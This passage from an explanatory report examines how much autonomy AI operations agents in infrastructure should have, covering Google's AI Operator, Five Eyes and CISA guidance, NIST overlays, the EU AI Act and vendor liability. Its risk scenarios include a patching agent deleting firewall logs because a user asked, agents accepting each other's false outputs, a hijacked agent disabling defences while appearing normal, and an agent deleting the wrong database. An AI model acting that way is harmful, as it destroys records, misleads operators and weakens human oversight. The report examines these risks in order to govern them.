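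The two sides disagree partly about whether anyone can tell in advance that an incident is minor. An agent probably can't judge this reliably, given how little the agents in that study responded to the possible damage. A restart can also hide a serious fault by clearing the alert for a few hours. Google has the gateway, not the agent, decide what may run without approval. This is a good safeguard against risks the gateway can measure, such as a lack of spare capacity, but a weaker one when the diagnosis is wrong, because the gateway may detect nothing unusual about the repair.

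Google could do much to settle the question by publishing how many repairs AI Operator has made alone, how many did harm, and how engineers performed on similar incidents. Until someone publishes such figures, the evidence supports letting an agent act alone on a short list of reversible repairs, each with a track record in the organization's own systems, but not on every incident labelled "minor".

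It would be sensible to also limit AI Operator to one repair attempt per incident without approval. Currently, if the first repair fails, it investigates again and plans another. A failed repair suggests that the diagnosis was wrong or that the incident isn't minor, so an engineer should approve the second attempt.

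## What do governments and standards bodies ask for?

Most official documents on AI agents in infrastructure are non-binding advice. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its strictest rules don't apply until December 2027, and most of the products described here will probably fall outside them.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it is less relevant to a classifier that blocks web requests. It sorts the risks into five categories and gives a scenario for each.

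| Risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure from the start | A support agent keeps relying on an outdated permission check |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way nobody intended, or someone manipulates it | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
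| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an error | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and each log shows only part of the process |

The categories overlap. The agencies list the patching agent, the confused deputy described earlier, under behaviour risks, but it could delete the logs only because its permissions were too broad. Several of their recommendations would have prevented the deletion, such as denying the agent write access to logs or holding any request to delete them until a person had reviewed it.

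Their firmest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

Here the agencies probably mean that an agent should do only low-risk work on its own. Taken literally, their advice would rule out much of what operations agents already do. The same guidance also recommends human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, which would be unnecessary if agents never did risky work. It warns against letting an agent approved for low-risk tasks move on to riskier ones by itself. People, not the agent, have to decide which tasks are low-risk.

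Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. Suppose an agent can free space on a full disk in one minute by deleting old files, or in 20 minutes by moving them elsewhere. Under this advice, it should move them unless the service can't wait.

### Does caution slow defenders down?

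Attackers don't have to follow any of this advice. If they automate while defenders wait for approvals and standards, caution could do more harm than the mistakes it prevents would. The agencies want AI agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and the delay could give an intruder more time.

A later notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), issued on 24 July after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, is more encouraging. The Directorate still describes agents as a potential "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and urges organisations to keep adopting AI for security. It recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy as confidence in them grows.

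The two documents are compatible, because the May guidance also recommends increasing autonomy gradually and returning to tighter limits after failures. The May guidance focuses more on where to start, while the July notice focuses more on what agents could eventually do for defenders.

The agencies therefore respond to the objection by recommending that organisations adopt agents in stages. They also warn that an attacker who takes over an agent can use its access to disable defences while the agent appears to work normally. If defenders give an agent broad powers so they can respond faster, an attacker may gain those powers too.

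This is a good answer for many actions. For example, an operator can reasonably treat isolating a laptop as low-risk and let software do it immediately. The answer is weaker for actions that are both urgent and disruptive, such as disconnecting a server that thousands of people use. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, but during a fast attack the approval may come too late. They also don't specify what error rate or how long a track record would justify more autonomy.

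### When a wrong action has physical effects

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, for example in dams and wastewater plants. A wrong command there can injure people, which restoring a backup can't undo. Because of this risk, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, is stricter than the Five Eyes guidance, though it is expressly voluntary.

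The document has four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before staff notice it. If a model only makes recommendations, these can go through the plant's normal process for approving changes.

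One example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The plant sends sensor data out of its network for the model to analyse, and staff then schedule the repair. The agencies favour sending data out because the model then needs no permanent connection into the plant, which an attacker could use to reach the equipment. If the prediction is wrong, the company may replace a part too early, but the model can't shut the generator down.

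Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. That requires staff who can still run the equipment by hand, so the agencies recommend training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own observations.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST, the US standards agency, is developing "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

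Both agent overlays are still proposals, so operators don't yet have a finished NIST overlay for assessing an operations agent. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025, but the outline that NIST (2026) released in January covers only predictive AI, such as classifiers.

SP 800-53 already includes controls for identifying users and limiting their access, but it is unclear how they apply when an agent uses an engineer's account or starts other agents. An overlay could explain this. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that when one agent delegates work to another, the system should record who granted the permission and when it expires. CISA and its partners also want logs to distinguish an AI system from ordinary users and machines.

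### Which products the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a "safety component" in running public utilities (water, gas, heating and electricity), road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, usually the vendor, determines the intended purpose.

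Recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law, narrow this further. One in the amendment says that systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation do not have a safety function. An older one, Recital 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

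The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft adds the condition that the authorities must have designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity". The same system could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

The first three rows below come from examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. The last two apply the same reasoning to products like those described earlier.

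| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud data centre | Yes, at a designated critical entity | It protects people and the building |
| Handling of support tickets, or prediction of network load | No | It improves the service |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of a power grid's networks | No | It only looks for attacks and alerts staff |
| Agent that restarts cloud services | Probably not | Its purpose is automation and service efficiency |
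| Security tool that disconnects industrial controllers | Unclear | Its purpose is cybersecurity, but its actions can affect physical equipment |

The last row is unclear because the tool in the Commission's grid example operates independently of the systems that control the grid. The example doesn't settle whether a tool that can disconnect those systems is still "solely" for cybersecurity. The fourth row is also uncertain, because an agent's mistake could take down servers that a hospital needs. A court might then decide that the agent's failure endangers people, even though safety was never its purpose.

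The guidelines won't remove this uncertainty completely. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

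### What the Act requires, and when

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy.

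Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Google's system, with its automatic checks and "Red Button", resembles what the article describes.

Providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for this problem as divided asymmetrically between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness may not be enough, since the professional analysts in Bono's trial missed many attacks after seeing a wrong verdict.

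The July amendment postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. These dates are fixed, and according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies should not expect another delay if technical standards are late.

A high-risk system already on the market by then will have to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The recital on this exemption doesn't explain whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change. If it does, a product that gets a new model every few months could lose the exemption.

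Vendors and operators already have some lighter duties. Both must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Since August 2026, people who interact directly with an AI system have also had a right to know it. Separately, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, whether or not they contain high-risk AI.

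### Who is answerable for a vendor's agent?

Suppose a bank lets a vendor's agent repair its servers. The vendor replaces the model overnight, and the next day the agent deletes the wrong database using permissions the bank gave it.

The bank's customers would most likely hold the bank responsible, because it chose the agent, granted the permissions and set the approval rules. The bank might be able to recover its losses from the vendor, depending largely on their contract and on national law.

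Government agencies advise organisations to settle responsibility in advance. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability in their policies and decide who owns the risk. CISA and its partners say that people remain responsible for physical safety, and that operators should agree on roles with the AI's manufacturer and other suppliers, as they do for cloud services. Neither document explains how a vendor and its customer should divide a loss. The Five Eyes guidance also disclaims liability for any damage that results from following it.

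The AI Act helps the bank only to a limited extent. It sets separate duties for providers and for deployers, the organisations that use a system. The most demanding duties apply to high-risk AI, and this agent probably isn't in that category. Authorities enforce the Act mainly through fines, which wouldn't compensate the bank.

It may also be hard to prove what went wrong, since the agent's actions may be logged under the name of an engineer whose account it used, or the logs may be split among several agents. The bank would have to show that the new model was at fault rather than the broad permissions the bank had granted, when both may have contributed.

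A contract can reduce these problems. CISA and its partners advise operators of industrial equipment to get details of a product's AI features and the ability to switch them off. They want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also want cloud contracts to cover incident response and audits. A bank could ask for the same terms, along with advance notice of model changes. It could also ask for access to the agent's records, because the vendor may otherwise hold the evidence the bank needs to make a claim against it.
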